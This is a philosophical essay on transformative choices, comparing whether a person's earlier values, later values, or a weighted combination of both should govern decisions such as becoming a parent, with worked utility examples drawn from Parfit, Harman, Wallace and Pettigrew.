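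In these two cases the desire fades without any new judgement about its object. When someone gives up a desire because she no longer thinks its object is worth wanting, Parfit finds it plausible that she can rationally ignore the old desire, since it depended on a judgement she now rejects. He makes an exception for changes that the person herself regards as a corruption. But someone who thinks her values have become corrupt still believes what she used to believe, even if she cares about it less, so she has not completely left her earlier standpoint. The Russian landowner, by contrast, may not regard his change as a corruption.

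A person's values therefore seem to have authority while she holds them and normally to lose it when she sincerely gives them up, unless past selves deserve some weight of their own. This supports acting on present values before a change, but it counts against letting the old values govern afterwards, as the young Russian wanted.

If a desire can stop giving a person reasons because it is past, perhaps a future desire does not give her reasons yet. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, calls the view that only current desires give a person reasons, apart from reasons to take the means to something else, currentism. Parfit objected that some people may not care now about agony they will suffer later, but surely have a reason to prevent it. David Sobel tried to answer the objection with a transfer principle: if a person will later have a reason to get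 something, she has a reason now to help bring it about.

Shemmer thinks this principle demands too much. He imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to accumulating wealth. He does not condemn that life, but it doesn't attract him, and it seems odd that he should have to start working towards his fortune today. Future agony is a stronger case for the principle, perhaps because a person doesn't need any special outlook to find agony bad. But even if future agony always gives people a present reason to avoid it, this is little help to the child-free woman, whose present and future values differ on which life is worth living.

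### Growth and the wish to improve

A more serious worry about judging by the earlier values is that people's present faults could block their growth. Suppose a bigot could take a job alongside people he despises and knows he would come to like them. By his present values, this change would be a corruption, so he has the same kind of reason to turn down the job as Gandhi has to refuse the pill. A seven-year-old who finds romance disgusting could refuse adolescence on similar grounds. Pettigrew warns of "parochialism or conservatism" if people cannot rationally escape their current values.

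A defender can answer that the bigot reasons correctly from bad values, and that other people may condemn those values and try to change them. This preserves the view as an account of rational choice, but it means a person can rationally refuse a change that would have been good for him.

The bigot's case also suggests that the view treats everything a person might learn about value as corruption. Parfit replies that if someone believes she is growing wiser and can predict a particular change in her opinions, she has in effect already changed her mind, because she now thinks the later opinion better justified. This reply works best when she can say what she will come to think. Pettigrew's Cheragh knows only that writing her novel would give her higher literary standards and that the novel would fall short of them, so although she may already trust those standards, she cannot yet apply them.

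Someone might also distrust her present values out of modesty, since she has no special reason to think she is wiser now than she will be later. Parfit notes that people sometimes get worse, as when poets make worse selections of their own poems for each new edition. He adds that if she should give her later values equal weight because they are as likely to be right, she should do the same for the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right.

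The defender can also point out that many people's present values include a wish to improve. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in all things and frivolity not at all, but would like to value frivolity a little more. Giang's friend Gail seems to him to strike the right balance, and he is sure that spending more time with her would gradually bring his preferences into line with hers. His present wish to value frivolity more gives him a reason to seek her company.

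Appealing to a person's wish to have different values does not help when the person has no such wish. A contented bigot does not want to become tolerant. A child-free woman may be glad that she prefers her present life, and if she became a mother she might be equally glad that she preferred motherhood. Pettigrew observes that preferences about preferences often change along with the preferences themselves, so the same conflict arises between the earlier and later higher-level preferences. It is also unclear why higher-level preferences should take priority. In one of his examples, a person who likes a television talent show wishes he preferred Handel, and hates himself for the snobbery of that wish.

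How much the defender concedes depends on what the person wishes for. Giang knows in which direction he wants to change and roughly how far, so his present values can guide him and give him a reason to stop if he starts to find everything a joke. Someone else may wish to value whatever is really worth valuing, including things she cannot yet appreciate. She needs a way to tell improvement from corruption. A deep enough change will always look like corruption if she judges it by her present values alone. But if she accepts whatever her later self would approve of, she has no grounds for refusing the murder pill, because anyone who has taken it approves of murder. She might ask instead whether the change would come from seeing more of the world or from a drug that bypasses her judgement. She would ask this because of her present values, but the answer could give her reason to trust values she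 does not yet share.

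## The view that the values held after the change should govern

Someone who plans to defer to her later values can say that by then she will have lived both with and without a child, whereas now she has lived only without one. She can add that her later self will have to live with the result, and that it seems unfair to bind her later self to the tastes of a younger self whose outlook she no longer shares.

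Having to live with a decision gives a person a stake in it but does not improve their judgement. The Russian landowner will lose his estate if his wife keeps her promise, so he has a stake even if his values have got worse. His wife may therefore owe him some consideration, but he could still be wrong about who should own the land. To show that the later self judges better, a defender of this view has to rely on what that self has learned.

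### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill proposed a test of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To show that some pleasures are better in kind than others, he suggested asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not out of a sense of duty, then it is the better pleasure, even if it brings more discontent. If they disagree, the majority decides. A fool's preference for his own life over that of Socrates doesn't count, because he knows only his own.

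By this test, the child-free woman cannot yet judge because she has not been a parent, while the parents she has talked to all favour having a child. The vampires are even better judges, since all of them used to be human. Harman uses Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures to answer studies in which parents are often less happy than other people. She thinks that raising a child may be a higher pleasure, worth having even if everyday life becomes less happy.

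But Mill wanted judges who can still appreciate both of the pleasures being compared. He knew that some people who have noble tastes in youth later care only for comfort. He did not treat their preference as evidence that comfort is better, because he thought they had lost the capacity for the finer pleasure before they gave it up. The same condition might disqualify a vampire who can no longer enjoy sunlight. Whether it also disqualifies a mother who no longer feels what a free weekend was worth to her may depend on how well people remember what they used to feel.

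Mill's test also suits pleasures that one person can try in turn, but nobody can try whole lives in turn. As Harman points out, anyone who compares her life with one she might have had knows only one of them from experience. A mother of fifty remembers being childless at thirty, but she has never been childless at fifty, and a childless woman of the same age has never been a mother. By Mill's standard, neither is fully competent to judge the choice they both faced.

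### "I'll be glad I did it"

People usually consult their later selves more simply, by asking whether they will be glad of a choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. Someone might reason in the same way when choosing between a lucrative job with eighty-hour weeks and one that pays less but leaves time for family. Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, rather than feeling happy.

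This reasoning fails when the gladness will rest on a mistake. A drug might lead someone to make terrible choices and be pleased with all of them. An explorer might know that her expedition will turn up misleading evidence of a great discovery, so she will come home glad she went. Harman sets these cases aside and asks whether people can rely on gladness that will be reasonable and well informed.

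Harman argues that they sometimes cannot. A fourteen-year-old is thinking of conceiving a child. She knows that motherhood would be easier if she waited, and that a child now would make it much harder to get a good education. But she knows she would love the child and would not wish him away. If she concludes that she should conceive now, she is reasoning badly, yet her argument has the same form as Harman's argument about the paper.

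Harman suggests that both arguments rely on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge what is valuable. Some philosophers accept a parallel principle for beliefs. If a forecaster knows that tomorrow she will reasonably be 80 per cent confident of a storm, she should be 80 per cent confident today, because she already knows the opinion of someone at least as expert as she is.

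Harman argues that the principle could hold for beliefs but fail for preferences. The forecaster's beliefs about the storm aim at the truth whenever she holds them, and the truth about the storm stays the same. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, which changes.

Harman argues that the young mother's later gladness is reasonable, even if waiting would have been better. A critic could try to save the principle by denying this and saying that perhaps she ought to wish that she had waited. In Harman's view, the mother can admit that her life would have been easier and that she would have loved a later child just as much, and still reasonably not wish that her son had never existed. Her love for him makes this preference reasonable. At fourteen she had no son to love, so she could not have justified the same preference then. A reasonable attachment to what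 exists can therefore make someone glad of a choice that was not the better one.

Na'aman (2015), in *Loving, Valuing, Regretting, and Being Oneself*, distinguishes reasons for forming an attachment from reasons that come from having one. A woman's kindness is a reason to become her friend, whereas her being free this afternoon is a reason for someone who is already her friend to spend it with her. Similarly, the boy gives his mother a reason to be glad that she conceived him, but he gave her no such reason before he existed.

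Harman's other main case is more controversial. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech. If they decide against it, deafness will shape his friendships, interests and character. They will love him as he is, and neither he nor they will wish that he had become a completely different person. Harman still thinks they should choose the implant, because she believes deafness takes away more than it gives. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) does not accept that a deaf life is worse and expects many members of the Deaf community to reject the comparison too.

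The case against Reflection for Desires doesn't depend on the Stevie example. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceives now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will probably come to value that child above any healthier one she might have had, but this is a poor reason not to wait. Harman does need the Stevie example for a stronger claim, that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The young mother's case doesn't support that claim, because her decision was at least good for her son, who would not exist if she had waited.

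Harman also imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime, which would change her character but give her no new person to love. At present she does not mind what others would call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The Reserves would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value both traits. Harman denies that this shows she should join. A recruit might reply that army life taught her what toughness is worth. That may be true, but the recruit would be equally glad if the training had only made her admire tough people.

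Harman's paper matters more to her than the film, both that evening and the next morning, which explains both why she should work on it and why she will be glad she did. She therefore treats predicted gladness as evidence that a choice is right, but other facts can defeat this evidence. It loses its force if the gladness will be unreasonable, or if it will come from misleading evidence, love for someone, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

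These exceptions cover many of the large decisions people most want guidance on. Howard complains that they leave the reasoning useful mainly for mundane matters, such as finishing papers and getting children to bed.

### How gladness spreads to the past

A mother who is glad of her son is usually also glad that she decided to have him, though in principle she could be glad only of her son. Wallace (2016) explains the connection in *Précis of The View from Here*. He defines affirmation as a preference, similar to an intention, that something in the past should not have been otherwise. Its contrary is all-in regret, the preference that it should have been otherwise. A mother who affirms her son's existence commits herself to affirming whatever was necessary for it, including her decision to conceive. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic. In his *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from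 Here* (2016), he welcomes Niko Kolodny's comparison with intending an end, which commits a person to intending the necessary means.

The commitment extends beyond the mother's own decisions. If her grandparents met because a war had driven them from their homes, her son would not exist without the war. Wallace accepts that, for all we know, love commits people to affirming atrocities without which those they love would never have been born, and he calls this a modest form of nihilism. This conclusion gives a strong reason to distinguish affirming something from judging it to be good. The mother's inability to wish that the war had not happened does not justify the war, and Wallace holds that her inability to regret conceiving her son does not justify that decision either.

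Wallace makes the same criticism of Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family, goes to Tahiti and cannot regret leaving once his art has succeeded. On Wallace's reading, Williams thought this inability justified the decision retroactively. Carla Bagnoli reads Williams differently. She thinks Gauguin's ground project already justified leaving, which explains why he need not regret it later. If so, the justification comes from values he held before he left, and his later approval adds nothing to it. Wallace replies that it is hard to see what could have justified the decision before Gauguin succeeded.

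Some critics doubt that gladness has to spread in this way. A man can be glad that he took an umbrella, given that it rained, without having any view on whether it should have rained. A mother might likewise be glad of her son, given that she conceived him, without having a view on whether she should have done so. Wallace grants that this attitude is coherent but doubts that people usually take it towards those they love. The later standpoint gains little either way, because if gladness about a child spreads to everything that led to him, it spreads to bad causes as easily as to good ones, and if it does not spread, it is not an opinion about the decision.

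### When either choice will bring gladness

A further problem is that the woman's later values depend on what she chooses. Suppose her values will stay the same if she remains childless. With the utilities invented for her earlier, she would then rate the two lives as follows.

| | Later value of a childless life | Later value of motherhood |
|---|---|---|
| She stays childless | 8 | 3 |
| She has a child | 4 | 9 |

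In each row, she values the life she has more than the one she gave up. The reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it" therefore supports both having a child and not having one. She cannot follow her later values until she knows what they will be, and they depend on the decision she is trying to make.

She might try to break the tie by asking which choice would leave her more strongly glad. Harman's counterexample is Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. Mary knows that a fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, so she should not have another. If she did, she would find it unbearable to think of that child not existing. If she did not, she would be only mildly glad of having been sensible. Having the child would leave her more strongly glad even though it is the wrong choice, because love produces stronger gladness than prudence does.

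The case of the fourteen-year-old suggests that a person can choose wrongly even if she will be glad either way. The girl will be glad she conceived if she does so now, but if she waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad that she waited. Harman still thinks it would be unreasonable for her to conceive now.

Howard concludes that people must consult the attitudes they would have in all the relevant possible futures. The argument is mainly about parents deciding for their children, but Howard extends it to people's choices for themselves. If someone will reasonably be glad of a choice and would reasonably have regretted the alternative, the two predictions together can justify the choice. Harman's decision to work passes this test, because she would have regretted going to the film. If she had been choosing between the paper and an evening with an old friend, she might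 have been glad of either, and her gladness about the paper would not have shown her which was better. Howard therefore denies that gladness about a single option is evidence on its own, even when the choice will not transform anyone.

The test does not settle Stevie's case, because he will reasonably be glad whichever decision his parents make. Howard does not infer that the two options are equally good. Stevie's parents must still decide between them on other grounds.

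Both choices can also lead to regret. Howard's example is Milo, from the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who wants to be out of school when he is there and in school when he is not. Pettigrew's example of the novelist Cheragh is more serious. If she writes her novel, her standards will rise and make her wish she had not bothered. If she does not, she will keep her present standards, which the book would have met, and wish she had written it. A rule against doing anything one will regret would forbid both options. Howard notes that Milo may have other kinds of reasons, such as school being good for him, and Cheragh may too.

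Howard's principle might mislead people even when one choice would bring gladness and the other regret. Harman considers a similar principle and asks whether a reasonable aversion could make someone regret the better choice, just as a reasonable attachment can make someone glad of the worse one. She looks for a clear example in torture but does not find one. A woman who endured torture to save her child, for instance, could not reasonably regret it. She leaves open whether such aversions exist. If they do, Howard's principle could sometimes favour the worse option.

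### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, uses the fox as its model of an adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to what is available. Elster argues that it is hard to justify keeping the grapes from the fox by citing his preferences, since he thinks them sour only because he is convinced that he cannot have them. This is an objection to the view that a fair distribution only has to match what people want, which would mean that nobody could object to keeping the grapes from the fox.

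Some people deliberately change their desires to fit the world. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* contrasts Stoics and Buddhists, who may want such desires and plan their characters accordingly, with the fox, whose desires change through a mechanism that works without his knowledge.

Howard applies Elster's idea to the journalist A. J. Liebling's story about an old clown of the Fratellini family. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and the clown later blessed him for it. He would presumably also have been glad if his father had left his legs alone. But the injury took away most of the other lives he could have led, so his father could not have known whether he would truly value clowning or talk himself into accepting it. Howard therefore discounts the son's gladness about the injury, but not the gladness he would have felt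 without it, so the father would have been justified in leaving his legs alone. The argument does not assume that walking comically is worse than walking normally.

Howard thinks Stevie's parents can resist a similar argument. They can reasonably believe that a deaf child who learns sign language can pursue the same variety of worthwhile lives as a child with an implant, and that some of the limits he meets come from how other people treat him.

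Discounting adaptive preferences does not settle the child-free woman's choice, because each option eventually rules out the other. A mother can no longer lead the childless life she might have had, and a childless woman of fifty-five can rarely bear a child. Either woman may have come to accept what she can no longer change.

### Adjustment and learning

John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who gives a patient shock therapy that will make her abandon a philosophical belief and approve of the treatment. If someone asks why she will approve, the psychiatrist can only answer that he treated her. Howard agrees that this explains her approval without justifying what he did. Likewise, if a nudge, a small change in how options are presented, causes people to approve of it, their approval doesn't justify the nudge.

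But Howard thinks Rawls is too quick to dismiss later approval altogether. All values have causes, such as a person's upbringing and relationships. If the treatment simply implants the patient's approval, the approval counts for nothing. It may count for something if she develops new values over time and can defend them without mentioning the treatment. A boy whose parents made him learn the piano might later approve because he hears things in music that he used to miss. However, being able to give reasons is not enough, since a recruit to a cult may also be able to give many.

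The person's experience since the change also matters. The fox changes his mind about the grapes without tasting one. A mother's higher opinion of parenthood comes from years of looking after a child, so it may contain real knowledge. Her lower opinion of the career she gave up may be less reliable, like the fox's opinion of the grapes, because she has had no further experience of that career.

Another check is to see what she wants if the lost option returns. If an offer of her old job fully revives her interest in it, she had probably just adjusted to being without it. A reservist can leave the army and find out whether she still values toughness as a civilian, but a mother has no comparable way to find out whether she would rather never have had a child.

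Defenders of the later standpoint do best to appeal to the later self's considered comparison of the two lives instead of her gladness. Harman imagines a mother who admits that she would be glad of her child even if having him had been a bad choice. She has also considered what she gained and lost and what her life would otherwise have been like, and she concludes that her life is richer. Harman thinks that other people can learn from her testimony, but that they should ask for her reasons and doubt her conclusion if she mainly says that she could not bear to be without her child. This version of Mill's test requires more of a competent judge than having lived both ways.

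The child-free woman could accept everything this mother tells her about being a parent and still disagree with her conclusion. The mother has learned how tired parents get and what it is like to hear her child read for the first time. She also thinks that raising a child is worth the tiredness. She may have discovered this, or motherhood may have changed how much she minds being tired. The child-free woman has good reason to defer to her if it is a discovery, but less reason if what she minds has changed. A childless woman of fifty-five might also weigh her own life just as carefully and conclude that she was right not to have children.

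## The view that earlier and later values should both be counted

Someone might try to count both her present and her later values, since deciding entirely by her present values ignores the self who will live with the result, and deciding entirely by her later ones may mean giving up everything she now cares about. Bricker (1980) explained in *Prudence* why counting both is hard. When we call a person prudent, we are judging her with respect to her life as a whole, but her idea of the good at one time may conflict radically with her idea of it at another. We would need to know what is good for her overall, which we cannot learn from her preferences at any single time.

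Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and possible future selves. The present self chooses on behalf of the group, much as an official chooses for citizens who disagree about what matters.

### A weighted average

Each self has its own utility function and a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The utility of an outcome for the whole person is the weighted average of the utilities that her selves give it:

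U(o) = Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ(o)

Here o is the outcome, Uᵢ(o) is the utility that self i assigns to it, and wᵢ is that self's weight. Only selves who exist in an outcome help to determine its value.

Take the child-free woman again, with a new set of invented numbers, and leave her past selves aside for now.

| | Rating by her present self | Rating by the later self who leads that life |
|---|---|---|
| She stays childless | 8 | 7 |
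| She has a child | 4 | 9 |

With equal weights, staying childless scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5 and having a child scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5, so she should stay childless. If she gives the later self a weight of 0.8, staying childless scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.2 and having a child scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.0, so she should have a child. The two options score the same when the later self's weight is two thirds, and having a child scores higher at any weight above that.

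These sums assume that she knows how she will feel. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she will come to rate motherhood at 9 and a 0.3 chance that she will rate it at 2. With a weight of 0.8 on the later self, the bad outcome scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. The expected utility of having a child is then 0.7 × 8.0 + 0.3 × 2.4 = 6.32, which is less than 7.2. For motherhood to be the better choice, she would have to be about 86 per cent confident that she would come to rate it at 9.

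The 0.7 is her present estimate, and Pettigrew sees no need to average it with the estimates of her other selves. All of them are trying to find the truth, so she can treat what she knows of their opinions as evidence and revise her own. He compares this with deciding for a group. If one member considers what the others believe and then relies on his own best estimate, nobody can accuse him of unfairness, but the others can complain that he ignored what they care about if he relies only on his own values.

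This argument from fairness works best for selves who will exist whatever the person decides. Fernando will retire whether or not he promises part of his pension to charity, and his retired self could fairly complain that his younger self never considered him. But if the woman stays childless, the mother she would have become will never exist to complain. The mother's rating of 9 may still be a reason to have a child, but fairness to her does not explain why.

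The woman cannot avoid the numbers by letting her selves vote. A vote uses only the order in which each self ranks the options, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that if every self prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must too. Another is that the combined ranking of two options must not depend on how any self ranks a third. A third condition is that no single self always gets its way. Someone who always follows her present values deliberately violates this last condition.

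### Why not look for a single set of values?

An easier solution would be to find something that the person values throughout, as the brother who hated broccoli always valued enjoying his food. Pettigrew accepts this for tastes in food but not for every change of values. His character Chinara wants to have written a novel, but she will stop caring about this as soon as the novel is finished. If all that mattered were getting what she wants while she wants it, she would gain nothing by writing the novel, yet writing it seems rational. The same solution also implies that Aneri should take any job that would change her values to fit it well enough.

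Pettigrew also declines to settle the question by people's preferences about their preferences, since these can change too. David Strohmaier, in his 2021 review of the book, suggests that this option deserves more than the three pages it gets, especially since Pettigrew discusses preferences about preferences again in a late chapter.

Someone who believes in objective value might say that the woman's changing values are only changing opinions about how good the two lives are, so she could treat the whole problem as one of finding out the truth. Pettigrew agrees that some things are objectively better than others. But for this solution to work in every case, there would have to be an exact fact about how much better it is to study particle physics than to play in a band, and he finds that extremely implausible.

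### Judging a life while leading it

The table leaves out what the mother would think of the childless life and what the childless woman would later think of motherhood. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) gives a reason for leaving such ratings out. He considers someone who knows that he will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and being married if he doesn't. Like Cheragh with her novel, this person will regret either choice. Bykvist argues that what counts is how a person feels about a life while he is leading it, not how he would have felt about a life he never led.

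Suppose the man would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8 if he were married, and single life at 3 and marriage at 5 if he were single. Either way, he would prefer the life he didn't have. On Bykvist's view, only his rating of the life he is leading counts, so he should marry, because 6 is higher than 3. This restriction also undercuts "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, since a mother's gladness depends partly on how she feels about a childless life, which she is not leading.

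It is less clear what the restriction implies about the woman's present rating of motherhood. If the relevant life is her years as a parent, she is not yet leading it, so her present rating of 4 doesn't count and motherhood scores higher, 9 to 7. If it is her whole life from birth, she is already leading it, and her present feelings about how it will continue, which Pettigrew's average includes, may also count.

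In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist adds that we risk incoherence if we hold both that preferences determine what is better for a person and that desires determine what is good for him. Suppose the man would dislike marriage if he married, but would dislike single life even more, and would like single life if he stayed single, but would like marriage even more. He would prefer marriage either way, so marriage seems better for him. But he would dislike his marriage, which makes it bad for him, and like his single life, which makes it good for him, and a bad life cannot be better for him than a good one. Counting only his feelings about the life he is leading removes the contradiction. It also favours staying single, but he would then spend his life wishing he had married.

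### Putting two selves on one scale

All these sums assume that a rating of 9 from one self means more than a rating of 7 from another. To measure how strongly someone wants something, decision theorists look at the risks she would take to get it. They might give her worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best 10. If she is indifferent between staying childless for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, her utility for staying childless is 8. But the endpoints are arbitrary. A scale from 0 to 5 would represent her preferences just as well, as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

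The choice of scale can reverse what she should do when two selves are involved, though it makes no difference when there is only one. If we measure the mother on a scale half as long, her 9 becomes 4.5, although she feels the same. With a weight of 0.8 on the later self, having a child now scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.4, against 7.2 for staying childless. No common weight for the later self would now favour having a child, because both ratings of that life are lower than both ratings of the childless one.

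Moving the zero point also causes a problem. If we subtract 3 from all the mother's ratings, her 9 becomes 6 and having a child scores 5.6. In a decision for a fixed group of people, this would not change the ranking, since every option would lose the same amount. But the mother exists in only one of the two outcomes, so only that outcome's score falls.

Economists have long asked how anyone could compare the strength of two people's desires, and Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with raising the same problem in 2015 for two selves of one person. Someone who thinks the problem has no solution could still rank one option above another when all the selves concerned agree. But this approach would give the child-free woman no answer, because her present self and the mother she could become disagree.

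The economist John Harsanyi thought that one person could compare other people's well-being by imagining being each of them. Aneri might ask, for example, whether she would rather be her friend Ben in his situation or her friend Camille in hers. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that such preferences make better sense than critics have supposed, but are not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being. If Paul is right that the child-free woman cannot imagine being a mother, these preferences help her even less, since she would have to imagine it to compare that self with her present one.

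Another rule scores every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse ways for a life to go. Each new worst outcome is scored 0, which raises the scores of the outcomes between it and the best. The rule therefore counts a lemon ice cream as worth more to Michael only because he has imagined something worse.

Aneri might instead line up her earlier and later scales using things she values as much as ever, such as chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The moral philosopher Jacob Ross made a similar suggestion for comparing moral theories. But her utilities attach to whole outcomes, and an outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream also includes her job. Once she values police work more, she will rate every life as a police officer more highly, whatever ice cream she eats in it.

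Pettigrew therefore asks people to match intervals. The mother used to rate parenthood at 4, her ordinary childless life at 8, and a childless life in her ideal job at 9. Suppose she looks back and judges that parenthood has risen in her estimation by as much as the gap she used to see between it and life in the ideal job. That gap was 5, so she must now rate parenthood at 9. Suppose she also judges that her ordinary childless life has fallen by as much as the gap she used to see between it and parenthood. That gap was 4, so its rating has dropped from 8 to 4. Together these two judgements fix the zero and the unit of her new scale. The halved scale would now be a mistake, since it would make parenthood rise by only half a point.

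Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask, because people only have to compare differences, not sense the absolute strength of a desire. But one of the differences is between the feelings of two selves, and anyone who doubts that we can measure such a difference will also doubt this comparison. The woman also needs the result before she becomes a mother, so she has to predict a judgement she cannot yet make.

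Even on a common scale, the answer can depend on how finely she describes the outcomes. Suppose the mother's 9 is an average, because she rates parenthood at 10 if her child thrives and 0 if not, and is 90 per cent confident that the child will thrive. The woman deciding thinks parents are too optimistic and puts the chance at 50 per cent, though she rates parenthood at 4 either way. If she treats having a child as a single outcome, she uses the mother's 9 and gets 8.0 as before. If she treats a thriving child and a struggling one as separate outcomes, she applies her own probabilities, so the mother's average falls to 5 and having a child scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8. Pettigrew accepts that his method is sensitive to this, and answers that she should describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves cares about.

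### Fixing the weights

The woman still has to decide whether to give her later self a weight of 0.5, 0.8 or something else. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory's account of rationality does not help her, because it requires only that the weights add up to 1. The second part of Pettigrew's book discusses which weights are reasonable, but does not claim that any particular ones are rationally required.

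The result of giving every self the same weight depends on how many selves are counted, so the method is less neutral than it sounds. If the woman counts one self now and one later, equal weights favour staying childless, by 7.5 to 6.5. If she counts a new self for each of the next forty years, and their ratings stay the same, her present self gets only one forty-first of the weight. Equal weights then favour having a child, by about 8.9 to 7.0.

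She might give less weight to selves who are further away in time. She needs a reason other than being less sure what they will want, because her probabilities already allow for that uncertainty. Discounting distant selves can also leave a person open to exploitation. If Fernando's scheme allowed withdrawals, he might pay a fee now to commit his money to charity and another fee in retirement to get it back. Pettigrew denies that a person whose values have changed is irrational just because he can be exploited.

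According to Burri, Pettigrew sets the weights mainly by shared psychology, an idea he takes from Parfit. A later self deserves more weight the more memories and values it shares with the present one. This keeps people from abandoning their values as soon as another set would be easier to satisfy. It also lets weights differ between outcomes. The woman might give the later childless self 0.8, because that self would still be much like her, but the mother only 0.6. Staying childless then scores 7.2 and having a child scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.0, so the small reduction in the mother's weight reverses the earlier result.

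The selves we would most want to exclude can still share most of our psychology. The murder pill would change only one of Gandhi's values. The murderer would have nearly all of Gandhi's memories and most of his character, so he might deserve a high weight by this standard, and his delight in the pill would then count in favour of taking it. To avoid this result, Gandhi would have to give some values more importance than others when he judges how alike two selves are, or discount the murderer on moral grounds.

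Burri makes a similar point about Fernando. In the published version of the example, he would prefer in retirement to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself to give it to charity, and shared psychology supports this because Fernando shares more with his present self than with his retired one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buy the portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her retired self because that self's values are morally better. The theory can allow this, but only because it lets almost any consideration that someone thinks relevant affect the weights.

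Pettigrew thinks that past selves can also have a claim when their sacrifices put the present self where she is now. His character Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics, and she receives offers from a band and a university on the same day. If she can afford university only because her younger self went without holidays to save for a career in music, she may owe that self's values some weight. Her younger self's longing does not create a debt by itself, just as it seemed odd in the earlier cases from Parfit that a man should write poems because he once longed to be a poet. As Burri reports the view, the present self must also be benefiting justly from the sacrifice.

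### The future self as a third party

Paul's account of authentic choice leads to a different objection. Paul also says that in a big decision the current self tries to maximise utility for the future self. But averaging replaces imagining the future self's life from the inside with something closer to a survey, in which the woman asks how highly the mother would rate her life, weights the answer and adds it to the total. The woman seems to be treating the mother as another person whose wishes she must accommodate, although she herself would be the mother.

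Pettigrew accepts much of this comparison. In his view, the present self receives the power to decide from an earlier self, holds it for a while, and then passes it to the next. While she has it, she has something like a moral duty to consider her other selves' values, though she may give her own a little more weight. She can rationally choose to have a child she does not now want, just as a citizen can rationally vote against his own narrow interests for the sake of others.

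This explains how the mother's wishes could matter to the woman even if she cannot imagine having them. It does less to answer the worry about authenticity. A citizen who votes for his neighbour's benefit keeps his own values after the election, but if the woman defers to the mother's wishes, she will lose some of her own values. She may want a say in that loss because it will happen to her, and a duty to be fair to someone else does not account for this.

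### Whether the dispute moves into the weights

If the woman gives her later self a weight of 0, she judges entirely from her earlier standpoint and stays childless, by 8 to 4. If she gives it a weight of 1, she relies only on her later selves and has a child, by 9 to 7. People who think that one standpoint should govern can accept the formula and argue for a weight of 0 or 1. The formula still makes their disagreement more precise. Two friends advising the woman might agree about all four ratings and differ only over whether her later self should get a weight of more than two thirds.

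Pettigrew admits that the duties to other selves in his theory leave "a lot of wiggle room". Burri thinks the rational part of the theory is mainly useful for checking a decision after it has been made, since a person has a reason to reconsider a decision that no set of weights could justify. She doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much better practical guidance.

The weights may also depend on which self sets them. Suppose Fernando always gives 0.7 to whichever self is choosing and 0.3 to the other. His younger self rates giving the money to charity at 8 and keeping it at 4, and his retired self rates them at 3 and 7. When he signs up, charity scores 6.5 and keeping the money scores 4.9. Once he has retired, the larger weight goes to his retired self, so keeping the money scores 6.1 and charity 4.5. He could avoid the reversal by fixing a single set of weights for his whole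 life, but each self would have reason to want a set that favored his own values.

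## The view that no standpoint can settle the choice

Neither of Fernando's selves can defend his preferred weights without relying on the values in dispute. Some philosophers conclude from conflicts like this one that neither a person's present values nor her later ones can settle a choice that puts her own standards at stake. She still has to act, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, L. A. Paul, Agnes Callard and Ruth Chang each describe a way of doing so, though they disagree about where ordinary reasoning fails.

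### Big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1985), an early version of her *Big Decisions*, describes four marks of a big personal decision. It is likely to transform the core of the person's beliefs and desires. She cannot reverse it, or could do so only with prohibitive losses. She knows both these things and believes she has a genuine choice. Finally, the option she rejects keeps a "shadow presence" in her life, and she may go on measuring her success or failure against it. Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved may be an example. Another is a gifted young person's choice between becoming a concert pianist and becoming a physicist.

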